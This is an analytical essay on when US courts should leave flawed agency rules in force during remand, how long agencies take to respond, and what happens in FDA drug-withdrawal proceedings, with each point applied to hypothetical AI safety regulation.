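Daugirdas studied how judges decide whether to leave a flawed rule in force, using rulemaking cases from the decade after *Allied-Signal*. In ten challenges, the court found the agency's reasoning inadequate and applied the *Allied-Signal* test, and it cancelled the rule only once. Daugirdas concluded that judges applied the test's first factor so leniently that it screened out hardly any cases. A better explanation is conceivable for most rules, and in several of the ten cases the judges required little more than that possibility. Judges also seemed to mention the test mainly when they had already decided to keep the rule.

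If that last suspicion is right, the one-in-ten figure is misleading, because cases in which the court cancelled a rule without mentioning the test would not be among the ten. Daugirdas found the ten by following citations from earlier cases in which the court had kept a rule, and warned that the list might be incomplete. The sample supports the criticism that the test has little effect, but it does not show that flawed rules nearly always survive.

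Courts sometimes send a rule back to the agency without saying whether they are cancelling it. This happened in 28 of the 61 remands in a database compiled by the law professor William Jordan. A developer in such a case would not know whether the restriction still applied to it. Daugirdas recommended that courts hear separate arguments on the remedy after deciding the merits, which would also have helped in the North Carolina case. Some judges now do so. In a 2025 Medicare payment case, a federal trial judge ruled against the government in September and then asked both sides for further briefs on whether to cancel the rule.

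### Comparing the cost of the two mistakes

Under the ordinary test, a judge has to weigh doubt about the agency's reasoning against the amount of disruption, and the two have no common unit. The *Yale Law Journal* essay adapts Posner's formula to try to make these factors comparable.

What counts as a mistake now depends on the agency's eventual response, rather than on a final judgment. If the court keeps a rule that the agency later repairs, or cancels one that the agency later drops, the court chose well and its choice cost nothing in error. Let P be the probability that the agency cannot repair the rule. Keeping the rule is a mistake with probability P, and its cost is mainly the burden of complying with a rule that fails in the end. Cancelling is a mistake with probability 1 − P. Its cost is the harm done while no rule applies, plus the expense of making the rule twice. The judge should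 keep the rule when

P × (harm of wrongly keeping it) < (1 − P) × (harm of wrongly cancelling it)

If the two sides are equal, the court should cancel, since vacatur is the normal remedy.

Suppose an agency requires developers to have outside experts test powerful models for help with biological weapons before release. A court finds that the agency ignored a cheaper test that several companies had proposed. The judge expects the remand to take 18 months and sees a 30% chance that the agency cannot justify its rule. Complying costs developers $20 million a month in fees and delayed sales, or $360 million over the remand. Without the rule, the public bears an expected harm of $10 million a month, or $180 million, and dismantling and rebuilding the testing system costs another $60 million, for a total of $240 million.

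Keeping the rule has an expected error cost of 0.3 × $360 million, or $108 million. Cancelling it has an expected error cost of 0.7 × $240 million, or $168 million. The judge should therefore keep the rule, even though wrongly keeping it would cost more than wrongly cancelling it. The expected costs are equal when P is 240 ÷ (360 + 240), or 40%. If the agency had ignored something more important and P were 45%, the expected cost would be $162 million for keeping the rule and $132 million for cancelling it, so the judge should cancel it.

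The answer can also depend on how long the agency takes. If the court ordered a new decision within six months, wrongly keeping the rule would cost $120 million. Wrongly cancelling it would also cost $120 million, with $60 million in harm to the public and the same $60 million for rebuilding. The break-even point would rise to 50%, so the judge should keep the rule even with P at 45%. The deadline changes the answer because the rebuilding cost does not depend on time. This assumes that the agency can do as good a job in six months as in eighteen.

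A judge would have little data for estimating P. Daugirdas followed up nine older cases in which the D.C. Circuit had left a rule in force, and in two of them the agency adopted a different policy. That would suggest P is about 22%. If so, a judge should keep a rule unless wrongly keeping it would do more than three and a half times as much harm as wrongly cancelling it. But judges left those nine rules in force partly because the rules looked repairable, so P is probably higher across all flawed rules. It could be higher still for AI rules, because the evidence about a model can change a lot during a remand.

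The North Carolina case shows that P is hard to define. If P is the chance that EPA could not fix that particular rule, it was close to 100%, and the court should have cancelled the rule. The court's reversal makes sense only if P is the chance that no comparable limit would follow, which was small because the statute required EPA to act. The essay treats a "substantially equivalent" rule as the same rule, so a judge would have to decide how similar the two must be. If an AI agency replaced one safety test with another, the public would have been protected throughout, but developers might have wasted most of what they spent on the first test.

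The formula also assumes that P is the same whichever remedy the court chooses, which is doubtful. An agency that has to start over may drop a controversial rule that it would have defended had the rule stayed in force. But an agency whose flawed rule still applies has little reason to hurry.

### When the agency no longer wants its rule

After an election, a federal agency may be as reluctant to defend its rule as Colorado's officials were to defend the AI law that xAI challenged. The new leadership may tell the court that its predecessors made a mistake and ask the judge to send the rule back or cancel it. Cancellation would let the agency get rid of the rule quickly, without the public notice and comment that a repeal normally requires.

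Judges have disagreed about whether to cancel a rule before deciding if it is lawful. In a 2010 case about protected habitat, the judge refused to cancel the designation at the government's request, because doing so would have let officials repeal a rule without consulting the public and without any court finding it unlawful. A year later, in a case about a threatened species, another judge cancelled a rule in much the same position. In 2022, the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's judgment that had cancelled a water pollution rule without first deciding whether the rule was lawful, but did not explain why.

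The error-cost formula favours the hostile agency if the agency will certainly never reissue the rule, because cancelling the rule then can't be a mistake in the formula's sense. But the Yale essay argues that judges are poor at predicting what agencies will do. Suppose wrongly keeping a rule would do 2 units of harm and wrongly cancelling it would do 100, and there is a 90% chance that the agency would repeal the rule if it stayed in force. Keeping it has an expected harm of 1.8 units, and cancelling it has a higher expected harm if the chance of the agency reinstating it exceeds 1.8%. A lost lawsuit, a serious accident or another election could easily make reinstatement that likely.

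The essay leaves open a deeper problem that this reply does not solve. Under the formula, whether the court made a mistake depends on what the agency finally does. If a hostile agency lets a cancelled AI rule die and somebody then misuses an untested model, the court's decision does not count as a mistake, although the harm is just as great.

### Whether the law allows it

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a reviewing court "shall" hold unlawful and "set aside" agency action that is arbitrary or capricious (5 U.S.C. 706). In *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994), a case about two accountants whom the securities regulator had suspended, Judge Raymond Randolph argued in dissent that "shall" leaves courts no choice, that setting aside a decision means cancelling it, and that remand without vacatur "rests on thin air". He added that the many earlier cases did not establish that the practice was lawful,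 because no party in them had squarely challenged it.

Defenders answer that courts have always had some discretion over remedies. Ronald Levin, whose 2003 article is the standard defence, argues that a judge may find a rule unlawful and still decline to cancel it, much as a judge may refuse an injunction to a party that has proved its case. Wald thought courts had inherent power to postpone cancellation while the agency corrected its errors. The Supreme Court seems to have accepted the practice in passing, and at least nine other federal appeals courts have used it. These are good reasons to expect the remedy to survive, though none of them deals directly with the word "shall".

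Another justification, which Judge Laurence Silberman offered in *Checkosky*, is that judges who can't tell what an agency's reasons were may send the decision back before ruling on whether it was lawful. Daugirdas finds this unpersuasive because a failure to explain is itself enough to make a decision arbitrary.

John Harrison, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, rejects the premise both sides share, that an unlawful regulation is binding until a court lifts it. In his view, it is void from the start, so a judge who declines to cancel it leaves nothing in force. On that view, a developer could ignore an AI rule that a court had found unlawful but not cancelled, and defend itself if the agency tried to enforce it. Few companies would want to risk large penalties to test that theory. EPA had a related worry in 2008, when it asked the court to make clear that its air pollution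 rule would not become void from the start once a temporary reprieve ended.

Some lawyers read "set aside" much more narrowly than either side in *Checkosky* did. They think it means only that the court disregards the rule when deciding the case before it, and everyone else stays bound. Sohoni argues in *The Past and Future of Universal Vacatur* that cancelling a rule for everyone is a legitimate part of administrative law that predates the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court left this question open when it limited universal injunctions in 2025. Two months later, it let stand part of a trial judge's decision cancelling the government's internal guidance in a dispute over medical research grants, again without settling the question.

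For an AI developer, the narrow reading would work much like a party-limited injunction. The company that won would escape the rule while its competitors remained bound, and the agency would have to decide whether to repair the rule for everyone.

The Supreme Court's 2020 decision on the Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a programme protecting people who came to the United States as children, raised another doubt about remand without vacatur. The Court refused to consider a later memo that gave fuller reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did John Roberts Just Put an End to Remand-Without-Vacatur?* reports law professor Christopher Walker's observation that this may have undercut the remedy, because an agency usually repairs a flawed rule by explaining it better afterwards. Judges were still weighing the remedy five years later, so the prediction has not come true so far.

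The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Corner Post* may have made remand without vacatur more useful. The Court held that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, so a company founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule from 2027. Ascher, in *A Tool for Navigating the Post–Corner Post World*, sees remand without vacatur as a way to keep such suits from eliminating rules that whole industries have come to rely on.

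### Careless agencies and winners who gain nothing

Even if remand without vacatur is lawful, it may lead agencies to justify their rules less carefully, because they can expect a rule to stay in force even if they lose in court. Brian Prestes, a critic of the remedy, argues that agencies would skimp on reasoning at the start, knowing that courts would send back only some of their rules and that they would have to do the missing work only for those. For AI, this could mean that developers bear the burden of restrictions based on too little testing.

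Supporters see a benefit in the same effect. Fear of losing in court has made some agencies reluctant to write major rules, so they rely on informal guidance, which the public has less chance to comment on. If losing did less damage, they might return to open rulemaking. Bagley (2017), in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, makes the related complaint that courts usually throw out an agency's action even when doing so seems out of proportion to the error.

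Levin doubts that agencies would become much more careless. An agency can't easily predict whether it will lose, let alone which remedy the court will choose, so it is unlikely to adjust its effort to the expected remedy. This argument is convincing only while the remedy stays unpredictable. If courts adopted a clear rule in favour of keeping safety restrictions in force, agencies could plan around it, and Prestes's objection would be stronger.

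A developer could also spend two years proving that a restriction was unlawful and remain bound by it after winning. If that became the normal result, fewer companies would sue, and agencies would face less scrutiny. Daugirdas found no evidence either way about whether the remedy deters lawsuits. If it does, it would probably deter small developers most, because they can't spread legal costs over many products. In *Allied-Signal*, the Commission could limit the harm by refunding overpaid fees later, but an agency can't give back the time a developer loses to a delayed launch.

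People who want stricter rules, by contrast, have more reason to sue when courts remand without vacatur. If a court vacates a safety rule because it is too weak, the group that challenged it may end up with no rule, as North Carolina did between July and December 2008. Remand without vacatur would let an advocacy group challenge a weak AI testing rule without that risk.

Companies sometimes prefer to keep a rule they have successfully challenged. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. When the case went back to the D.C. Circuit, most of the utilities that had challenged the rule asked the judges to leave it in force because they had already paid to comply.

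## How long agencies take after a remand, and what speeds them up

When a court sends a flawed restriction back to an agency, someone is worse off until the agency decides again. In the earlier example of a biological-weapons testing rule, shortening the remand from eighteen months to six changed which remedy the judge should choose. How long agencies actually take has to be pieced together from a few studies, most of them old.

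### What the studies measured

Schuck and Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) followed decisions that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in 1984 and 1985. As Daugirdas reports the figures, agencies finished almost two-thirds of these remands within a year, but one in ten was still pending almost five years later. The agency stage took seventeen months on average, so a minority of very long remands must have pulled the average up. The true average may be higher, because this one leaves out remands that had not ended. Even seventeen months would be long enough for several generations of AI models to replace the ones an agency had studied.

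Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* looked only at rules, to test the claim that demanding judges make rulemaking so slow and risky that agencies give up on it. He traced 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back between 1985 and 1995, and found that most agencies recovered fairly quickly. He concluded that judicial review obstructed agencies less than its critics believed.

Jordan's 61 cases include rules that the court cancelled and rules that it left in force, and agencies have much less reason to hurry with the second group. Daugirdas therefore searched the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, to see how agencies responded on the nine rules that the court had clearly left in force. In three of these cases, the agency took more than five years to respond.

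Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share of five-year delays could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Comparing them with Schuck and Elliott's cases is a little more informative. If only one in ten of these remands took that long, the chance of finding three or more among nine would be about 5%. That is some evidence that agencies respond more slowly when their rule survives, though Schuck and Elliott counted all kinds of agency decisions and Daugirdas counted only rules.

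The best recent figures come from immigration law. Walker and Saywell (2019), in *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, examined about two hundred decisions that appeals courts had returned to the immigration authorities. The agency took an average of 2.2 years after remand, with a median of 1.6. Walker writes on the law blog Notice & Comment that the agency released the files only after a years-long request, and with heavy redactions. These decisions concerned individuals and were made without public comment, so they are closer to an order against one AI developer than to a rule. The comparison is still loose, because immigration courts received nearly 550,000 new cases in 2019 and no AI regulator will have a backlog like that.

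Walker and Saywell also found that the agency discussed the judges' reasoning in nearly 80% of its new decisions, and at length in nearly 25%. But the slowest cases took many years. The Supreme Court sent Daniel Negusie's asylum case back in 2009, and he was still waiting for a final answer in 2021, sixteen years after the dispute began.

After a remand, an agency may make the same decision again with better reasons. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes a dispute over postal prices in which the regulator readopted the same formula with a revised analysis and the court then upheld it. The parcel company UPS had gone to court at least twice without changing the formula. The column also reports Schuck and Elliott's finding that agencies made major changes in 40% of remands, though the columnist had expected fewer and could find no recent data. The figure for Daugirdas's nine rules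 was 22%. In the testing-rule example, the break-even chance of failure was 40%, so one historical figure equals it and the other is below it. A judge in a case that close would get little help from them.

### Why an agency may leave a flawed rule alone

To repair a rule, an agency has to make a new decision. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) explains that an agency must have its justification when it adopts a rule and can't justify the rule with reasons it thinks of later. The agency therefore can't just send the court a letter with the missing explanation, even if that explanation would fill only a few pages.

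By the time a court remands a rule, the people who wrote it have usually moved to other projects, and Congress rarely pays for the extra work. Rosemary O'Leary, whose 1989 study Daugirdas cites, reviewed every lawsuit involving EPA from 1970 to 1988 and found only one instance in which the agency received more money to comply with a ruling.

Suppose a rule is worth 10 units a month to an agency, and repairing it would take staff away from other work worth 60. If the court has cancelled the rule, the agency loses 120 units by ignoring the remand for a year, so it will do the repair. If the court has left the rule in force, the agency loses nothing unless a judge later cancels it. With a 10% chance of that during the year, the expected loss is at most 12 units, so the agency will leave its staff on the other work. Judge Randolph called remand without vacatur, in which the rule stays in force,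 "an indefinite stay of the effectiveness of the court's decision".

EPA charged engine makers fees to pay for its testing programme. In April 1994, in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had not explained how it divided the costs. The judges assumed that EPA could easily supply the explanation, so they left the fees in force. EPA's lawyers drafted one, but four years later the agency had still set no date for finishing it. Jordan attributed the delay to the fact that the fees were still coming in and the challenger wasn't pressing for an explanation. EPA revised the fees in May 2004, ten years after the ruling, without expressly discussing the remand.

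A slow response to a remand does more damage when the challenger wanted a stricter rule. The American Lung Association sued because EPA had refused to tighten its limits on sulphur dioxide, a gas that can trigger asthma attacks. In January 1998, the court held that EPA had not adequately explained why the existing limits left no threat to public health. EPA promised an answer by December 2000 but missed that deadline. From 2001 to 2004, it repeatedly announced that it was still working on one. It adopted a new limit in 2010, twelve years after the ruling.

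The association had agreed to several extensions, at first because the Supreme Court was considering a related case about air standards. Daugirdas asks whether a group that has won in court should have to "baby-sit" the agency, but she also asks why judges should insist on an answer if the group doesn't. She suspects that agencies respond most slowly to challenges like this one. A group that proved an AI testing rule too weak might therefore wait years while developers kept releasing models under it.

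A developer may have reasons not to press the agency to act. If the rule barely burdens the developer, demanding a better explanation would only produce a rule that is harder to challenge in court. If the court has cancelled the rule, the developer benefits from delay.

Politics can lead an agency to act quickly even when its rule stays in force and it has an incentive to wait. In December 2015, the D.C. Circuit left EPA's rule on toxic emissions from power plants in force, and EPA published the missing finding on costs the following April. It had already collected most of the data, and the president who wanted the rule had less than a year left in office. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, add that EPA published just before an expected cut-off. Had it published later, the next Congress could have used a fast procedure to overturn the rule.

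Glicksman and Hammond suggest that an agency's speed depends on the court's remedy, the timetable, whether the agency and the president agree with the side that won, and how soon the presidency will next change hands. They drew these hypotheses from a few case studies and have not tested them on a larger sample. If they are right, an AI regulator whose president supports a restriction would fix it within months, while one whose president opposes it would not act on the remand unless a judge issued a specific, enforceable order.

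### The FCC's six years of silence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received two remands about the same payments between telephone companies and answered one far faster than the other. Dial-up internet customers of one telephone company often called an internet provider connected to another. Under a 1996 statute, the first company arguably had to pay the second for completing the call. The FCC thought these payments distorted the market and wanted to exclude them from the statute's payment scheme.

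The D.C. Circuit found the FCC's reasons inadequate in March 2000 and cancelled its ruling. The FCC responded in April 2001 with a different legal basis and caps on the payments, which it said would last three years. The court rejected the new basis in May 2002, but it thought there might well be another lawful ground for the caps, so it left them in force and set no deadline.

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Core Communications, Inc* (2008) describes what followed. In June 2004, Core, a small company that received the capped payments, asked the court to compel the FCC to answer. The FCC replied that its staff had finished a draft and sent it to the chairman, and the court ordered the agency to report its progress every 90 days. In March 2005, the FCC reported that it had opened a new proceeding on payments between companies, and the court dismissed Core's request. The new proceeding turned out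 to mention the remand in a single footnote. Core tried again in October 2007. On the day of the hearing in May 2008, the FCC's lawyer said that the chairman would do everything he could to respond within six months.

By then the caps had applied for seven years, with no valid legal basis on record. The judges pointed out that the FCC had also shielded itself from review, since Core couldn't challenge an explanation that did not exist. The FCC argued that the matter had become less urgent because customers were switching from dial-up to broadband. An AI regulator could likewise argue that a case had become less urgent because the developer's model had gone out of date during the remand, even though the regulator's own delay would be the reason.

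On 8 July 2008, the court gave the FCC until 5 November to explain its authority, with no extensions. If the FCC failed, the caps would lapse the next day. The FCC issued its order on 5 November, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2010. Core was therefore never under a wrongful restriction in the sense used here. It had been unable to find that out for almost eight years, yet the FCC explained its authority within 120 days once the court set a deadline.

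| Case | What the court did | Time the agency took |
|---|---|---|
| FCC payments, 2000 | Cancelled the ruling | 13 months |
| FCC payments, 2002 | Left the caps in force, no deadline | No answer after six years |
| FCC payments, 2008 | Set a 120-day deadline with automatic cancellation | 120 days |
| *Engine Manufacturers*, 1994 | Left the fees in force, no deadline | Ten years |
| *American Lung Association*, 1998 | Left the old limits in place, no deadline | Twelve years |
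| *Appalachian Power*, 2001 | Left the rule in force, then suspended its compliance date | Eight months from the new date |
| Power plant toxics, 2015 | Left the rule in force, no deadline | Four months |

Scholars and judges tend to write about the worst delays, so the table overstates how often agencies take a decade. It is more useful for comparing remedies, especially in the FCC case, where the agency and the issue stayed the same.

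### Deadlines and progress reports

The most direct way to speed up an agency is to set a deadline. When the D.C. Circuit left the food-stamp allotments in place in *Rodway v. USDA*, it told the agriculture department to finish a new rulemaking within 120 days. In *A.L. Pharma v. Shalala* (1995), it gave the Food and Drug Administration 90 days to justify a drug approval, after which the approval would lapse automatically. A court could treat a regulator's badly explained clearance of an AI model the same way. Judge Thomas Griffith cited both cases in the FCC dispute when he urged his colleagues to stop sending rules back without deadlines, saying the court was having to "clean up a mess we helped create".

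A remand deadline has to fit the work the agency must do. The FCC only had to state its legal authority, and the judges based its six-month deadline on the chairman's promise. An AI regulator that had to test a model again would need longer, and it might depend on the developer for access. If missing the deadline automatically cancelled the restriction, the developer would then gain by handing over its evidence slowly. A judge could remove that incentive by pausing the deadline whenever the developer is late.

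Automatic cancellation also lets an agency get rid of a rule it no longer wants by missing the deadline. In that situation, the court would do better to keep the rule in force until the agency makes a new decision, and to enforce the deadline by directly ordering the responsible officials to act. Such a deadline can force a decision without controlling its content. After EPA repeatedly broke promises about a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos, a court ordered it to decide by March 2017. EPA met the deadline, two months into a new administration, by refusing the ban.

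A court deadline may also lead an agency to pull staff away from a more dangerous problem, and the judge will seldom know what that problem is. Daugirdas recommends a separate hearing on the remedy, which would help because the agency would have to say what the repair involves and how long it needs. In a 1988 case about federal hiring, the D.C. Circuit did not know how long the repair would take, so it had the trial judge work out a timetable with the parties.

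If the court sets no deadline at first, a challenger has to come back and ask for one, and the test is hard to meet. The delay must be "egregious", which the D.C. Circuit does not define by a fixed number of years. It gave a transport regulator 60 days after a five-year delay, but it ordered the FCC to repeal two broadcasting rules after only nine months. Among other factors, the court considers any timetable Congress set and the agency's other priorities. It also tolerates delay less when health is at stake than in economic matters, so an advocacy group complaining of a weak AI safety rule might get its order sooner than a developer complaining of lost sales.

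Progress reports require almost no work from the court, but they achieved almost nothing in the FCC case. The agency reported activity that had little to do with the remand, and the judges accepted it. Reports help only if a judge reads them sceptically and will act on a bad one.

When a court retains jurisdiction, the same judges keep the case open until the agency decides. The D.C. Circuit did this in a miners' union's case in 1999, until the mine safety agency reached a final decision. Core had to file a new petition in 2007 and waited nine months for a ruling. If its case had still been open, it could have gone back to the panel that already knew the history. Retaining jurisdiction saves time once somebody complains, but it doesn't set a deadline for the agency.

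Daugirdas found that the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for agencies and required reports from them more readily before 1993, when it adopted its general test for leaving rules in force during a remand, than in the decade after. Leaving rules in force had become routine, and the judges had become less careful about it.

### Suspending compliance or delaying the cancellation

*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001) concerned limits on nitrogen oxides from power plants. EPA had based the limits on forecasts of how much electricity each state would generate, and some of the forecasts looked arbitrary. The court sent them back without cancelling the rule, then suspended the compliance deadline until EPA responded. EPA explained the forecasts within eight months of the revised date. The suspension reversed the agency's usual incentive to delay, because the programme could not start until EPA responded.

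Suspending compliance with an AI testing rule would expose the public to the same untested models as cancelling the rule, but the agency wouldn't have to issue the rule again from the beginning once it had supplied the missing reasons. Suspension works best before compliance begins, because developers avoid the expense and the public loses no protection it already had. If companies are already testing their models, a suspension could lead them to stop.

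A court can also cancel a rule but delay when the cancellation takes effect. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit struck down limits on pollution from plants that burn hazardous waste, but invited the parties to ask for a delay. The parties agreed on four months, and EPA issued interim limits in February 2002. EPA didn't issue permanent limits until 2005, but the interim limits applied in the meantime.

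Critics of remand without vacatur prefer this approach because the court does set the rule aside, which avoids the dispute over whether the statute allows remand without vacatur. The agency must also show why it needs the time, whereas under an open-ended remand the challenger has to press the agency to act.

The drawback, as Levin notes even while defending remand without vacatur, is that a company has little incentive to start complying with a rule it knows will soon be void. EPA made much the same point about pollution allowances in 2008. Any remedy that works by threatening to cancel the rule has this weakness, including the deadline in the FCC case. A shorter period reduces the loss of protection but gives the agency less time to get the replacement right.

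### Expiry dates and fallback terms

Before anyone sues, an agency or legislature can prepare for a defeat by giving a rule an expiry date. This limits how long a mistaken rule can last and makes a judge's decision easier. In a 1985 gas regulation case, *Maryland People's Counsel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the challenged programme had less than three months to run, and the court left it in place because cancelling it so late might have done more harm than good.

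An expiration date has to be binding. The FCC described its payment caps as a three-year measure, but it also said they would last until it finished a wider reform, and they were still in force after seven years. If the caps had expired in 2004, the FCC would have had to justify new ones or go without caps, and Core would not have needed the court to force an answer.

An expiry date of a year or two would also make an AI regulator look at current models before renewing a rule. But developers can challenge each renewal as a new decision, so expiry dates could add litigation. A rule could also expire during a remand. A one-year rule would expire before a remand of average length in Schuck and Elliott's study had finished, and a regulator that had lost interest could let that happen.

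A fallback term sets what applies if a court strikes down part of a rule. For example, if a court cancels an AI regulator's requirement for outside testers, the fallback could require developers to run the same tests themselves and keep the results for inspection. The court could then remove the unlawful part without leaving a gap.

Without such a term, judges have to work out afterwards what survives. In the 1990s, the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's limits on waste incinerators, and the agency had to ask for a rehearing. The judges then agreed to separate the defective part and keep the limits for large plants, because cancelling those would have significantly increased pollution. In a 1999 air pollution case, the court had to ask the parties whether an old standard would "spring back to life" if it cancelled the new one.

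A fallback that takes effect when an agency misses its deadline can also push the agency to act. In 1984, Congress required EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before it was buried. If EPA missed the final deadline in May 1990, burying the remaining listed waste would become illegal. This would have hurt industry more than EPA, so companies had a strong reason to want the standards finished, and EPA completed the last set that month. A similar AI law might bar the release of models above some level of capability until the regulator issued its testing rule. Developers would probably challenge such a severe fallback in court, and a regulator that wanted a ban could get one by not issuing the rule.

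Milder terms carry less risk, but the agency still has to justify them when it issues the rule. A fallback also fails along with the main requirement if the court finds that the agency had no power over the subject.

### Remands after *Loper Bright*

Most of the cases in these studies date from the forty years when federal courts followed *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in June 2024.

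The change should matter least when an agency has explained itself badly. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that courts should remain highly deferential when they review an agency's reasoning, because otherwise judges risk replacing the experts' policy judgment with their own. An AI regulator that lost because it ignored a cheaper test could still repair its rule by considering that test and explaining why the test fell short. Daugirdas's nine cases were mostly of this type, so they remain a rough guide.

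The end of *Chevron* deference matters much more when an agency has misread its powers than when it has explained a decision poorly. Under *Chevron*, a judge who rejected one reading of a statute could send the case back for the agency to choose another, as the Supreme Court did in *Negusie* in 2009. Now the judge will normally settle the meaning, and an agency that loses can't fix the problem with a better explanation. It has to find a different statute or ask Congress for a new one.

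That could shorten some disputes. In the FCC case, the judges suspected in 2002 that another legal ground existed but left the agency to find it. A court today might ask both sides to argue the point and decide it at once. But it might still send the case back, because another long-standing doctrine lets a court uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave.

It is uncertain how many more cases agencies will lose. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them, and they sided with agencies nearly 25 percentage points more often when they applied *Chevron* than when they did not. They applied it 77% of the time, which implies that agencies won about 77% of the cases with *Chevron* and a little over half of those without it.

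The gap probably exaggerates the effect of deference. Judges may have set *Chevron* aside most often in cases the agency would have lost anyway, for instance because it had adopted its interpretation of the statute informally. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875, says that the link between deference rules and agencies' success is unclear and that the rules may not matter at all.

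An AI regulator relying on a statute older than the technology is more vulnerable than most agencies to a ruling that it lacks authority. If a court finds that the statute doesn't cover AI testing, the agency will have almost no chance of fixing the rule on remand, and a deadline would only end the rule sooner. The judge would then have little reason to keep the rule in force, except perhaps long enough for Congress to act.

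## Enforcement delay in medicines, pesticides and mergers

Agencies can also be slow before any court is involved. In two American disputes over medicines, the maker never went to court, yet one dispute lasted almost five years. A pesticide dispute and a European merger case show the opposite problem, in which a restriction stayed in force for years before judges cancelled it. All four cases left unusually full records, so they are useful for measuring how long each step took. They do not show how long such disputes normally last, because a company that gives in early leaves little to study.

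### Two medicines that stayed on sale

In October 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to withdraw its approval of Baytril for poultry, which it had granted four years earlier. Baytril was Bayer's brand of enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to whole flocks of chickens and turkeys in their drinking water. Doctors treat some food poisoning with a closely related drug. The FDA had concluded that Baytril was producing resistant *Campylobacter* bacteria in poultry, and that people who caught them were harder to treat.

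Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA let it onto the market in February 2011 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold on early evidence if the maker then runs a trial to confirm that it works. The first trial had found fewer early births, but the confirmatory trial, almost four times as large, found no effect on early births or on the babies' health. Its results came in 2019, according to BioPharma Dive, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020.

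Both products stayed on the market throughout because the FDA had to offer the maker a hearing before withdrawing an approval. Nobody used the emergency power to suspend a drug first. The dates below come from the FDA's *Enrofloxacin for Poultry; Final Decision on Withdrawal of New Animal Drug Application* (2005) and *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

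| Step | Baytril | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the maker's request for a hearing | 1 month | 9 days |
| Request to the FDA's agreement | 15 months | 10 months |
| Agreement to the hearing | 14 months | 14 months |
| Hearing to the hearing officer's decision or report | 10 months | 3 months |
| That document to the final decision | 16 months | 2½ months |
| Final decision to withdrawal | 6½ weeks | Same day |
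| Total | 58 months | 30 months |

In Makena's case, 24 of the 30 months had passed before the hearing opened. The rules gave the company 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to send its evidence, but set no time limit for the FDA to respond. In the last year of preparation, the presiding officer had to settle disputes over documents, draft questions for the expert committee and find members with the right expertise, according to her *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The maker, Covis, was a party to the document disputes, so the FDA did not cause all of the delay.

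The hearing could probably have been much narrower. The drug centre had proposed withdrawing Makena on two independent grounds, one of which was that the confirmatory trial had failed to verify a benefit. Covis agreed that it had failed, but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first one, so the drug might still help women at higher risk. The drug centre looked for a group of women in whom the drug worked and found none. The committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit and, according to Michigan Public (2023), 14 to 1 to take the drug off the market. The law allowed but did not require the FDA to withdraw a drug on that ground, so officials still had to decide whether to do it, but they could have decided that without two years of preparation.

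Baytril's slowest stage came after the hearing. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, ordered the drug's withdrawal in March 2004, but the order had no effect until the FDA's commissioner had reviewed it. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Campylobacter* (Cox, Copeland and colleagues, 2005), a letter with a Bayer co-author, corrected two scientists who thought the FDA had already withdrawn the drug. Bayer and a trade association filed 234 pages of objections. The commissioner called many of them "frivolous or trivial" in the FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, but he issued it a year after the last replies.

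Putting the burden of proof on Bayer did not speed up the case either. The FDA only had to raise serious questions about Baytril's safety, and Bayer then had to prove that the drug was safe. An AI law could put the same burden on developers, which would make a regulator more likely to win but would not make a developer hurry if its model stayed on sale until the case ended.

The FDA estimated that in 1999 about 9,300 people caught resistant bacteria from chicken, took a drug of Baytril's type and stayed ill longer because the drug worked less well. At that rate, about 45,000 people would have been affected over the 58-month delay, with a range of 25,000 to 75,000 given the uncertainty in the estimate. A quicker withdrawal would have prevented only some of these cases, since resistant bacteria can persist after the drug that produced them is withdrawn.

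Bayer gave up once delay no longer kept the drug on sale. On 26 August 2005, it asked the FDA to postpone the withdrawal, and the commissioner refused a week later. The commissioner's letter (Crawford, 2005) notes that Bayer had not claimed that it would suffer any harm. By 8 September, Bayer had decided not to go to court, according to The Poultry Site's *Bayer Commended for Ending 5-Year Opposition to FDA Ban* (2005). Bayer had fought for five years and stopped within a week of losing its interim protection, so it was probably getting much of the benefit from the delay itself, although it may simply have thought that it would lose in court.

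Most makers do not fight this long. Abbott voluntarily gave up its similar poultry drug, according to the FDA. Fortune (2023) reports that before Makena, the FDA had never formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. In earlier cases, the makers withdrew their drugs once the FDA made its intentions clear.

### The 2022 reform of accelerated approval

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, signed in December 2022 while the Makena case was awaiting its final decision, changed the withdrawal procedure but did not apply to cases already under way.

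The new procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, replaces the hearing with shorter steps. The FDA must explain the proposed withdrawal, offer the maker a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and invite public comment. The maker can appeal in writing to the commissioner or to an official who took no part in the proposal. It can also ask the FDA to consult an expert committee, unless one has already advised on the issue. The drug stays approved until these steps are complete, and the statute sets no deadline for any of them.

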